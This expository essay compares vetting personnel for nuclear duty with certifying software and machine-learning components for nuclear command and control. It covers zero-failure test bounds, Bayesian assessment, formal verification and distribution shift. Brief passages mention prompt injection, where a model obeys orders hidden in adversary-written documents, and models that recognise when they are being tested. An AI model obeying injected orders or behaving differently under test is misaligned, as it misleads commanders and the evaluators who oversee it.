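# How vetting people for nuclear duty differs from certifying machine-learning components

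## How are people cleared for nuclear duty, and how is software certified?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warning and orders. The US Defense Department screens people for nuclear duties under its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) and keeps evaluating them for as long as they hold the post. Engineers certify the system's software by writing down what a program must do, then assembling evidence that it does this and nothing else.

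Machine learning falls between the two. A learned component is part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is software, but engineers often want it for work that people used to do, such as recognising what is in a picture. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper by Goodloe from NASA's Langley Research Center, describes a clear division in older safety-critical systems, where authorities certify the hardware and software but license the human operator. Learned components do not fit neatly into this division, and several proposals would have authorities license them much as they license operators. For nuclear command, this raises the question of whether a learned component could qualify for a role in NC3 somewhat as an officer does.

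### The Personnel Reliability Program

The rules for clearing people for nuclear duty are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). Its latest change, in May 2022, only updated references and office names. The department has since been renamed the Department of War, and its official list of current manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still gave that change as the latest in July 2026. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (April 2024) reprints the manual and adds rules for Air Force and Space Force personnel. The official list doesn't include the services' own editions, so it doesn't show whether there is a newer Air Force version.

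The Department of Defense sorts nuclear posts into critical and controlled ones. A critical post combines access to weapons with technical knowledge, or gives its holder the means to cause a launch or custody of codes and emergency messages. Bomber pilots and missile crews hold such posts. Posts are also critical if their holders could degrade a "near-single-point-failure" element of the command system, meaning equipment with almost no backup. A controlled post involves guarding weapons or having access to them without technical knowledge; crane operators and convoy escorts hold these. Clerks and cooks in the same unit need no certification. The level of scrutiny depends on what someone could do in the post, and that principle, at least, applies to machines without much trouble.

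A certifying official judges each candidate. The official is an officer or civilian who is responsible for nuclear operations and has enough personal contact with subordinates to evaluate them continually. Candidates must be dependable, mentally alert, technically proficient and able to adjust to changes in the work, including emergencies. The official also looks for good social adjustment, emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. The version of the parent instruction quoted in President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* adds US citizenship and a security clearance. The manual sets no numerical score for emotional stability or any other personal quality, and no acceptable rate of error.

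Screening starts with a background investigation. A critical post requires Top Secret eligibility and a controlled post requires Secret, normally based on an investigation closed within the past five years. Investigators repeat the work every five years. People in designated command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations. If a unit needs someone before the investigation is complete, the certifying official may grant interim certification. The unit must then mark the interim status on that person's access papers, and it may not put two people with interim certification in the same two-person team.

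A clinician, whom the department calls the competent medical authority, reviews the candidate's health records or has trained staff do so, and examines the candidate if the records are inadequate. The clinician alone decides which medical facts bear on suitability, and the certifying official decides how those facts affect certification. The official also reads the personnel file in detail and then interviews the candidate in person, separately from the routine briefing for newcomers. In the interview, the candidate learns the standards and the duty to report problems, whether their own or a colleague's. Drug testing is mandatory, and the Department of the Air Force tests its certified military personnel every calendar year.

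At this stage, the manual requires candidates to show only the potential for technical proficiency, although the parent instruction refers to people "fully qualified" for the post. Presumably the unit's own training supplies the rest. The PRP adds an assessment of each candidate's character and circumstances.

The certifying official judges a person's reliability using nine suitability factors, including alcohol use, debt and security violations. Together the factors make up a rough theory of why people become unreliable. For each one, the manual lists circumstances that count against the person and others that mitigate the concern. Unpaid debts, for example, are more concerning if the person also gambles and less so if they followed a divorce or a medical emergency. The official weighs the factors case by case, without a formula, to reach what the Department of Defense calls an "overall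 common sense judgment."

A few findings disqualify a person automatically, including a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder and any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. The same mandatory list includes the certifying official's own loss of confidence in the person, so an official can exclude someone whose record contains nothing disqualifying. This lets officials act on knowledge that no form would capture, but it also means that two officials could reach different decisions about the same person. The department guards against this more firmly for decertifications than for certifications. A reviewing official, one level up, must examine every decertification so that the standards apply uniformly, but reviews individual records before a certification only "as necessary".

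Once a person is certified, the certifying official must watch their behaviour and performance often, on and off duty, for as long as the posting lasts. The official draws on reports from supervisors, doctors, colleagues and the person concerned. In the Department of the Air Force, members who fail to report a problem may have their own reliability questioned. If a doctor there prescribes a sedating drug that could impair critical decisions, the certifying official must be told at once. If an airman has been unavailable for evaluation for more than 60 days, on deployment or on leave, the unit screens the records for that period and the official holds a fresh interview before the airman returns to nuclear work, even if no problem is known to have occurred.

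A suspension temporarily takes someone off nuclear duty without starting decertification. It lasts up to three months at first, and the certifying official can extend it by three months at a time, up to a total of one year. The Air Force requires any decertification to be complete before that year ends. To decertify someone, the official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and the reviewing official answers within another 15. The Air Force edition adds that losing certification is neither a punishment nor a ground for discipline, which should make people a little more willing to report themselves.

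A decertified person can return to the programme if the cause of the decertification no longer exists. The head of the service or agency has to approve, and the person then repeats the initial screening. For alcohol use disorder, the Department of Defense asks for intensive treatment, a year of strict compliance with aftercare and a psychological evaluation with a favourable prognosis. The certificate covers one person in one kind of post. It lapses when the holder moves to a job outside the programme, and a move to another nuclear post requires an interview with the new certifying official.

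### How engineers certify conventional software

Software certification focuses on a system's tasks rather than on character. Civil aviation is the usual model because of its safety record, and Goodloe describes the process used there. Engineers first collect the requirements, which state what the system is for, and carry out safety analyses of what could go wrong and with what effect. From these they derive a specification, which Goodloe calls "actionable" if it is precise enough to test or prove a system against.

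He defines functional correctness in logical terms. Let ψ describe the conditions under which the program S starts, and φ describe what the system must achieve. S is functionally correct if, whenever ψ is true and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ is true. For a program that controls a fuel pump, ψ might state that the tank gauge reads between 0 and 100 per cent, and φ that the pump is off whenever the reading exceeds 95. Once engineers have φ, they can agree without debate that a pump running when the gauge reads 97 per cent is a fault.

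The engineers then refine the specification into a design and the design into code. At each step they must show traceability, a documented link back to the original requirements and safety analyses, so that an inspector can check which requirement a line of code serves. Coding guidelines keep this manageable by ruling out some ordinary programming techniques, such as recursion and claiming extra memory while the program runs. Both make it harder to bound the resources the program will use.

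Testing should then show that the program meets its requirements, tolerates the faults engineers planned for, and does nothing unintended. The last is the hardest to show because nobody can write a test for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Engineers check for it indirectly by measuring code coverage, which is how much of the program the tests have exercised. If tests based on the requirements leave some code unexercised, either a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there, and engineers find out which.

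For the most critical aviation software, the guidelines require a strict form of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the pump program contains the rule "stop if the tank is over 95 per cent or the emergency switch is on", which is one decision with two conditions. The tests must produce both outcomes of the decision, make each condition both true and false, and use every entry and exit point in the code. They must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for this rule: neither condition true, only the first true, and only the second true. A large program needs many more tests, and any branch they miss shows up as a gap in the record.

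According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), current software requirements and validation techniques allow critical subsystems to reach failure rates below one in a billion (10⁻⁹).

### What changes with a neural network

A neural network, the usual form of learned component, is made of simple arithmetic units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, combines the results and passes a value to the next layer. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, and a large network has millions or billions of parameters. In the most common kind of training, engineers supply examples with the correct answers. An algorithm runs the network on the examples, measures its errors with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this until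 the network makes acceptably few errors. Engineers choose the examples and the training settings, and the algorithm then sets the final parameters without anyone choosing them.

Engineers can then freeze the model, so that its parameters no longer change once it is in service. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for helicopter and avionics makers, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the US Federal Aviation Administration separates these "learned" systems from "learning" ones, which go on adapting in operation, and that its first approvals will cover only learned systems. The restriction is sensible, because inspectors can identify and control a frozen model as they would any other piece of software. Engineers still need some care, because they train models on powerful computers and may deploy them on small ones aboard the aircraft, and differences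 between the two can introduce subtle discrepancies.

Freezing a component does not make the methods of the previous section work, and the first problem is the requirements. Goodloe gives the example of a classifier that names birds in photographs. Its makers may have many gigabytes of labelled pictures, but they cannot define a hummingbird in terms of pixels. If they could, they would have programmed the rule directly. The labelled pictures serve as the specification instead, but they do not specify the correct answer for any picture outside the collection.

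Machine learning also weakens traceability, for a related reason. An engineer can trace a line of pump code to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do this for a single weight in a network, because training adjusts all the weights together and none has a meaning that a person can read off. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, now asks developers to trace the data and training runs as well, so that an auditor can at least reconstruct how a model was made. This record helps find the source of a fault, but it doesn't explain why each part of the model is there, as a conventional trace would.

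Tests are also less conclusive. A test needs an oracle, a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and φ used to provide it. For the bird classifier, engineers hold back part of the labelled data and measure the percentage of cases in which the network agrees with the labels. The network's response to pictures unlike those in the collection remains undefined, so, as Goodloe puts it, engineers can offer at most a statistical argument.

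Coverage fares worst when applied to neural networks. A conventional program has many branches, and an input that follows one leaves the others untested, so the coverage figure shows how much of the program the tests have exercised. A network has hardly any branches, and it runs the same multiplications and additions on different numbers whether the picture shows a cardinal or a truck. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. That test shows only how the network handles one picture. A stricter measure might count a neuron only when its output passes some threshold, and one picture would probably not be enough to satisfy it. But Goodloe judges that activating every neuron is still neither difficult nor very meaningful.

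The National Academies compare the 5 per cent error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the one in a billion that critical subsystems can reach. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for wrong labels per picture and the second is for failures of a whole subsystem. A subsystem might tolerate many wrong labels if it takes several pictures a second and acts only on a consistent run of them. Even so, these differences would have to account for a gap of more than seven orders of magnitude, and the report's view is that statistical learning alone is essentially unable to close it.

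Some networks do not have this problem. Engineers already know how to build an aircraft collision-avoidance system by conventional means, so when they use machine learning for one, as in ACAS Xu, they can write an actionable specification and derive test oracles from it. Goodloe recommends that the field concentrate on such cases for now. The difficulty therefore depends more on the task than on the network. Much of the established method still works when people can state exactly what a component should do, but they cannot do this for the most attractive uses of machine learning.

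### Two illustrations

Two invented components show how this might look in NC3. Neither describes a system known to be in service.

Component A is a frozen classifier that labels early-warning sensor data. For example, it receives infrared readings from a satellite and labels them as a missile launch, space launch, natural source or sensor fault. A watch officer sees the label beside the raw data. Some of A's requirements are easy to specify. It must always return one of the four labels, and do so within a second, and engineers could verify both in the ordinary way. The most important requirement is that it label missile launches as missile launches, and here engineers face the same problem as in the hummingbird example. They have recorded and simulated launches, but no definition of a launch in terms of sensor readings that covers every case. They can at least mark each answer right or wrong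 when they know what really happened.

Component B is a large language model that summarises intelligence for commanders. A language model is a neural network that engineers train on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, and then usually train further for particular tasks. B takes in dozens of reports and produces a one-page summary. Its owners can freeze it, as they can A, but its answers are harder to mark because the same reports allow many acceptable summaries, and two experienced analysts might disagree over whether a missing sentence was important. A commander who reads only the summary has no way to notice the omission.

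On the Department of Defense's definitions, an analyst who did B's work without access to weapons, codes or launch messages would appear to need no PRP certification. It is less clear whether the operator at A's console would need it, and the answer could depend on whether the console counts as one of those near-single-point-failure elements. The programme mainly guards against people who could misuse a weapon or an order, and bad advice is largely outside its scope. Requiring PRP-style vetting for B would therefore set a stricter rule for the software than for the analyst it replaced. That may well be right, since a single model could write for every headquarters, while an analyst writes for only one.

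## How much can mass testing and mathematical proof show about a model?

Component A, the early-warning classifier, is much easier to test at scale than the watch officer who reads its labels. Its owners can copy it onto ten thousand computers and have each copy label different sensor records at the same time. Because the model is frozen, it processes the millionth record with the same parameters as the first. An officer changes slightly over a long run of simulated alerts, because he or she gets tired, improves with practice and starts to recognise how the instructors build their scenarios.

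Test results can also be pooled across copies of a frozen model, because it makes no difference which copy took which test. This doesn't work for people. If 100 officers each pass 200 scenarios, the 20,000 passes describe the group's average, and one of the officers could still be unreliable.

### The zero-failure bound

If a component fails on a randomly chosen case with probability p, it passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) use the complement, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the probability that a program fails at least once in n inputs.

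A clean record never rules out a bad component completely, since a bad one can be lucky. The usual compromise is to find the value of p at which such luck would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. The limit is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, for an officer who handles 200 simulator scenarios correctly, and one in a million for a model that handles 3 million.

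The table shows how quickly testing a person becomes impractical as the number of cases grows. It assumes that an officer can complete four scenarios every day and that 10,000 copies of the model each take a tenth of a second per case.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials needed | One officer | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent | 200 | 50 days | under a second |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 20 years | under a second |
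| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 2,000 years | 30 seconds |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 2 million years | about 8 hours |

As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the classical claim is that a component worse than the limit would have had no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. This does not mean that p has a 95 per cent probability of lying below the limit, or that the officer gets 1.5 per cent of scenarios wrong. The officer may be excellent, but 200 scenarios are too few to show it.

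A learned component will often fail some of its trials. One failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7/n, which is tolerable. But if Component A mislabels 30,000 of its 3 million records, its error rate is 1 per cent, give or take about a hundredth of a percentage point, and A isn't good enough. Even so, its owners have a measured error rate, which the PRP doesn't produce for an officer.

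### The billion-hour limit

Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance over 30 years of at least one such failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems.

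The zero-failure bound, applied to hours instead of cases, requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in real time would need 34 years to accumulate that many hours.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result by imagining a standard life test that runs until something fails. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years before the expected first failure, and 10,000 copies for 114 years. They doubted that anyone could afford more than ten copies, because they had in mind expensive fault-tolerant computers. Copies of a model are cheaper, but testing 10,000 of them would still take 114 years.

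Littlewood and Strigini put the point in a way that is hard to forget. They imagine an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion more requires observing a billion first.

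Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test records from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure that the system had reached. After 130, it was 70 times.

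Butler and Finelli worked out a way around the limit for systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight-control program reads its sensors ten times a second or more, so each hour of flight gives it at least 36,000 opportunities to fail, while a system that handles one input an hour has only one. If testers can feed the slower system a new input every tenth of a second, the expected test on a single copy falls from 1.14 million years to about 32 years. For a system that normally handles one input a day, the test takes 1.3 years, and for one that handles one a month, 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought this would rarely matter, since slow systems usually take longer over each input and testers also need time to check the answers.

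For learned components it could matter a good deal. Component A might process a recorded event in a fraction of a second, even if such events reach it only once an hour in use, and running ten thousand copies at once would cut those 32 years to little more than a day. Computing would then no longer be the obstacle, but a test of that size needs about ten billion different events, each correctly labelled. The events must be different because a frozen classifier will give the same answer each time it is run on the same record.

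A nuclear warning component may not need to meet the aviation figure. Littlewood and Strigini say that the requirement for a computer should come from an analysis of the larger system around it. They add that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because commanders give up some safety for sophistication in facing an enemy. A classifier whose label is shown to a trained officer beside the raw data should have a less strict requirement than one that triggers an alert by itself.

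The civil nuclear industry has dealt with this limit by not relying on reliability claims that exceed it. Littlewood and Strigini report that UK guidelines never allowed an assessor to assume better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so the plant needed separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. At the Sizewell B power station, according to Salako and Zhao, the target for the software-based primary protection was one in 1,000, and the hardwired backup had the stricter target of one in 10,000. Being 99 per cent confident of one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 trials without a failure. A frozen model can easily complete that many, at least in terms of computing time, but it is far more than any officer could sit through. Mass testing is most useful for moderate reliability claims like these.

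*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but that another part of the standard says such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The even-odds result assumes an observer who starts with no knowledge, but real assessors have some, perhaps from inspecting the code or watching the same team build similar systems. Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge. They express their initial beliefs as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and update it as test results come in.

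Few people have beliefs detailed enough to fill in a whole curve, so they tend to pick a convenient one, and its shape may then influence the conclusion without any evidence to support it. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, for example 90 per cent confidence that p is below one in 1,000. The method then finds, among all priors compatible with those beliefs, the one that gives the claim the least support.

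Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much more testing a claim can need when the assessor specifies only part of the prior. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99 per cent probability that the next 46 will also succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only how much of that prior lay below one in a million, between there and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case that fits those amounts, the same claim needs 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many. If one demand fails during testing, the totals rise to 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 in the worst case.

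So the method can make assurance harder. It makes it easier when the assessor has something strong to bring, and the strongest thing is a justified belief that the software may have no faults at all. Salako and Muhammad discuss this case, and it is simple enough to work through. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a program is faultless and has no view about how bad it is otherwise. Let u be the chance that a faulty version would get through a first run of tests. Given that the program did get through, the chance that it survives a second run of the same length is

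(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

At the worst value of u, about 0.49, the fraction is 0.97. An observer with no prior opinion would have had even odds.

The source of the 90 per cent is less obvious. It might be a team's record. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects will succeed in the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes give 92 per cent. But somebody would have to know that each of the ten earlier products met its target, which is the same problem as knowing whether the new one does.

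This approach seems unworkable for Component A in any case. Once a program fails a single test, the assessor must drop the belief that it is faultless, and with no other grounds for confidence the worst-case probability falls to zero. A conventional program for a small, well-understood task might contain no faults, but a classifier of sensor data will almost certainly have mislabelled something before it reaches the assessor. Component A's owners could still argue from weaker beliefs, but Salako and Muhammad accept that claims of ultra-high reliability often remain infeasible, and that the conclusions of conservative inference depend heavily on the stated beliefs.

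### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao looked at what happens if an assessor has small doubts about this. In addition to the failure probability p, their model includes λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If λ = 1, a system either passes every test or fails every test. Its chance of passing them all is 1 − p, however many tests there are, so a system with a failure probability of one in 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of a perfect record.

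They then gave their imaginary assessors a 5 per cent suspicion that failures cluster in this way, and another 5 per cent suspicion that failures alternate with successes. Under the conservative analysis, confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then levels off, and eventually falls towards zero. The suspicion of clustering causes this fall, because after a long enough clean run, tests that all resemble each other become a better explanation for the results than a good system. The suspicion of alternation makes no visible difference. An assessor who had assumed the tests were independent would have become steadily more certain.

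The assumption that trials are independent suits a frozen model better than a person. Salako and Zhao say it is reasonable if the software returns to the same state between demands. A frozen classifier that treats each record separately does this by design, and a language model does it if the testers clear its working text. An officer carries fatigue, mood and memory from one scenario into the next. With a model, the concern is how people make the tests. If they produce 3 million scenarios by varying 300 templates, and the model's success depends only on the template, they have effectively run 300 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1 per cent, hardly better than the officer's, instead of one in a million.

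Tests must also resemble the system's operational profile, which is the range of situations it meets in service and how often each occurs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, treat this profile as a probability distribution over all possible inputs, and measure a classifier by its probability of misclassifying an input drawn from that distribution. The same classifier's reliability can therefore be quite different in different places. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary software too, and add that engineers had no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

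No one can write down a reliable profile for a nuclear crisis. No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so no sensor has recorded such an attack, and no one knows what mix of readings, decoys, damaged equipment and messages from frightened people would come with it. Engineers can collect plenty of peacetime sensor recordings, which show fairly well how often Component A mistakes sunlight or a gas flare for a missile on an ordinary day. These recordings provide very little evidence of how often A would miss a real attack, or raise a false alarm during a tense week with unusual military activity.

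A large test can hide how little it shows about rare situations. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is a crisis, and testers draw 3 million cases at that rate. About 300 of them will be crises. If the model passes every test, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in a million overall but 3/300, or 1 per cent, in crises, which are the reason for having the system. The testers could generate 3 million crisis cases in a simulator, but the one-in-a-million limit would then apply only to simulated crises, which are based on someone's guess about what a real one would be like. No number of trials can settle how far good test behaviour will carry over to real use if the distribution of inputs shifts or the model can recognise when it is being tested.

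An officer's 200 scenarios come from the same guess, so testing people has this weakness too. But nobody quotes 1.5 per cent as the officer's failure rate in war, whereas a failure rate of one in a million for a model tends to end up in briefings.

Testers also need to know which answers were right. For Component A, they can label simulated launches as they create them. If the scoring still misses a random half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, which is tolerable. But if it misses every failure of one kind, perhaps because the people who labelled the data made a mistake that the model then learned, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

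Component B loses most of the advantage of mass testing because its intelligence summaries take a person so long to check. It could write 3 million of them quickly enough, but an experienced analyst who spent half an hour checking each one against its sources would need 1.5 million hours, or more than 800 working years. A second language model could check them much faster, but someone would then have to establish how often that model is wrong, and on which summaries.

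### What a proof can add

However many cases testers run, there are gaps between them. *ONR's The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation (2021)*, a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, illustrates this with two defects in a classifier that the tests miss because they lie between neighbouring test cases. Formal verification can close such gaps by proving mathematically that a system has some property for every input in a region, including untested ones.

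No person can undergo this. Nobody can write an officer down as a function and reason about every situation the function might meet. A frozen network is such a function, and its owners have all its numbers. In the form that Goodloe gives, they want to show that

∀x ∈ D. y = f(x) ⇒ φ(x, y)

For every input x in the region D, in other words, the network's output y satisfies the requirement φ.

A toy network shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The network takes one number x between 0 and 1 and has two neurons. One outputs 2x − 1 if that is positive and otherwise 0, and the other outputs 1 − 2x if that is positive and otherwise 0. The network adds their outputs to get y. The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. If x is at least 0.5, the second neuron outputs 0, so y is 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is less than 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0, so y is 1 − 2x, which is also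 at most 1. These two cases cover every possible x, so the requirement always holds.

Tools such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou automate this kind of argument with a constraint solver, which searches for an input that violates the requirement. If no such input exists, the requirement is proved. Each neuron of this type can be on or off, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, and the tool must rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

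Another technique, abstract interpretation, saves effort by working with ranges of values. In the toy network each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y can't be more than 2. This bound is correct and quick to find, but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. Correctly built methods of this sort never verify a false property, but they fail to confirm some true ones.

Engineers could usefully apply such tools to ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs are physical quantities such as the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed. They could define D as every situation in which another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, and φ as a rule against advising a left turn. Pilots and regulators can read and debate such a rule, and a proof would cover every combination of distance and speed in D.

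A classifier of images or infrared readings has no comparable rule, so researchers usually prove something more modest, called local robustness:

∀x. ||x − x₀|| ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

Here x₀ is one particular input, N(x₀) is the label the network gives it, and ||x − x₀|| is the distance between x₀ and another input x. The property holds if every input within distance δ of x₀ gets the same label as x₀. This matters because changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make a network change its answer. For Component A, engineers could take a recorded launch, set δ to the size of ordinary sensor noise, and try to prove that no such noise would change the label from "missile launch" to "natural source".

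The local robustness formula does not require N(x₀) to be correct. A useless classifier that labels every reading "natural source" is locally robust around every point, for any δ. The property also covers only a small region around each point, so thousands of proofs around recorded launches do not cover a new type of missile. Goodloe cites strong evidence that classifiers can be robust or accurate, but not both. If so, engineers who pushed too hard for provable robustness would end up with more wrong labels.

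Dong and colleagues doubt that an all-or-nothing proof is the right aim. A large network is rarely robust to every small change around every input, and a user who can accept some risk would rather know what proportion of the changes cause misclassification. They estimate that proportion locally and combine the estimates with the operational profile to get an overall probability of misclassification. This is more informative than a yes or no, but it requires a profile, which a proof about a fixed region does not.

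Size is the better-known obstacle. Goodloe reports that the proof tools work very well on small examples but are hard to scale up, and Dong and colleagues name the size of the model and the number of inputs as the main limits. Those judgements are several years old, and the limits may well have changed. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and found little variety in the data or the types of model that researchers used, so the evidence behind the early successes was also narrow.

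Faster tools wouldn't supply the missing requirements, though. Goodloe considers the shortage of actionable specifications a bigger problem than scale, and thinks many groups verify robustness partly because they have few other properties to verify. The same shortage affects runtime verification, in which a separate monitor checks the system's behaviour while it operates. A monitor can check that an aircraft stays inside a permitted area, but not that a classifier has correctly recognised a bluebird or a missile.

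Even a sound proof applies only to a formal description of the system. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that proofs can contain errors, and that a proof about a formal model doesn't show how well the model matches the world. If engineers prove a property of the trained network but the computer in the warning centre rounds numbers differently, they have to show that the property still holds there. If the satellite's sensor degrades in a way that the chosen δ doesn't allow for, the theorem is still true but no longer covers the sensor's output.

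For Component B, engineers could enforce a page limit or require every summary to cite at least one report. A commander cares more that the summary leaves out nothing that would have changed the decision, but nobody has a formal property φ that expresses this requirement.

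## Does behaviour in a test predict behaviour in service?

Suppose Component B, the language model that summarises intelligence, sat the same written exam as a trainee analyst and answered every question correctly. A unit would expect a person with that result to do well in the job, and would usually be right. The exam tests only a small part of the work, so the unit infers how the person will handle the rest from what it knows about people.

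### What an exam shows about skills it leaves out

Psychologists developed the theory behind such inferences to test things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the theory to language models. A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers intend. An exam for analysts has face validity if it looks like a sensible test of analysis, and content validity if its questions cover every important part of the job. Designers can judge both by reading the exam. They also need to know how its results correlate with those of other tests, which requires data from candidates.

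*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) deals with these correlations. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree with each other, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of other abilities. If AIME 2024 and MathBench both measure mathematical reasoning, for example, a model's score on one should give a fair idea of its score on the other. The simplest mathematical version is the latent factor model, which in its usual form treats the score of candidate i on test j as

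xᵢⱼ = λⱼfᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the candidate's unobservable ability, λⱼ is how strongly test j depends on it, and eᵢⱼ is everything else, including luck. If all the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors on different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. If λ is 0.8 for a written exam and 0.7 for performance on watch, the correlation is 0.56, so officers who score one standard deviation above average in the exam will perform, on average, about half a standard deviation above average on watch.

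Those two values would come from a population of people. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on quite different ones, so examiners can leave many abilities untested. This correlation is one of the oldest findings in psychology. Component B doesn't belong to that population, so the same formula can't be applied to its score.

Researchers can estimate new values of λ from the scores of many models. That seems worth doing, but the models come from a few companies and have similar designs and training data, so the pattern might not hold for the next design. Newer models might also do better than older ones at everything. All the tests would then correlate, and the correlations would provide little evidence about whether an exam measures analysis in particular.

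Examiners don't test skills that every human candidate has. No exam for analysts checks whether a candidate will obey an order that someone has slipped into a source document. Language models sometimes obey such orders, a weakness called prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the most capable model the company has broadly released, reports that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of such attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23 per cent. About one attack in 480 still worked. Component B would read documents that adversaries wrote, some of them perhaps with B in mind, and a perfect mark in the analysts' exam would not show whether it would obey orders hidden in them.

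Even for people, licensing authorities don't rely on the exam alone. Goodloe points out that many also set a minimum age and require an apprenticeship. The apprenticeship sometimes lasts years, and candidates who cannot handle critical and seemingly chaotic situations drop out during it. He adds that researchers do not adequately understand what maturity or a mentor's evaluation contributes. This makes it hard to design an equivalent for a model, because nobody can say what it would have to measure.

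The problem mostly doesn't arise for Component A, the early-warning classifier. Its testers give it sensor records to label, which is the same task it does in service, so they don't have to infer one skill from another. The test records do need to resemble the ones it will receive in service.

### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in service. The National Academies describe several causes. The training data may not cover all the conditions in which the system has to work. For instance, a system trained on clear photographs of stop signs will have difficulty recognising them in harsh conditions. Component A might receive data from a partly blinded sensor or about a missile that no one has recorded. Developers may also train on simulations because real examples of rare and dangerous events are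 scarce, and the simulations may differ from reality in ways they did not foresee. Component A's developers would have to rely on simulations for every example of a launch in a nuclear attack.

Performance can fall even if the training data contain every type of case, because training tends to reduce errors on common cases by allowing more on rare ones. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at one with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans. Suppose A mislabels 0.1 per cent of ordinary events and 20 per cent of events that occur while many other heat sources are in view. If these events make up 1 per cent of the test, A's overall error rate is about 0.3 per cent. If they make up 30 per cent of what A receives during a war, the rate is about 6 per cent, twenty times higher, although A has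 not changed.

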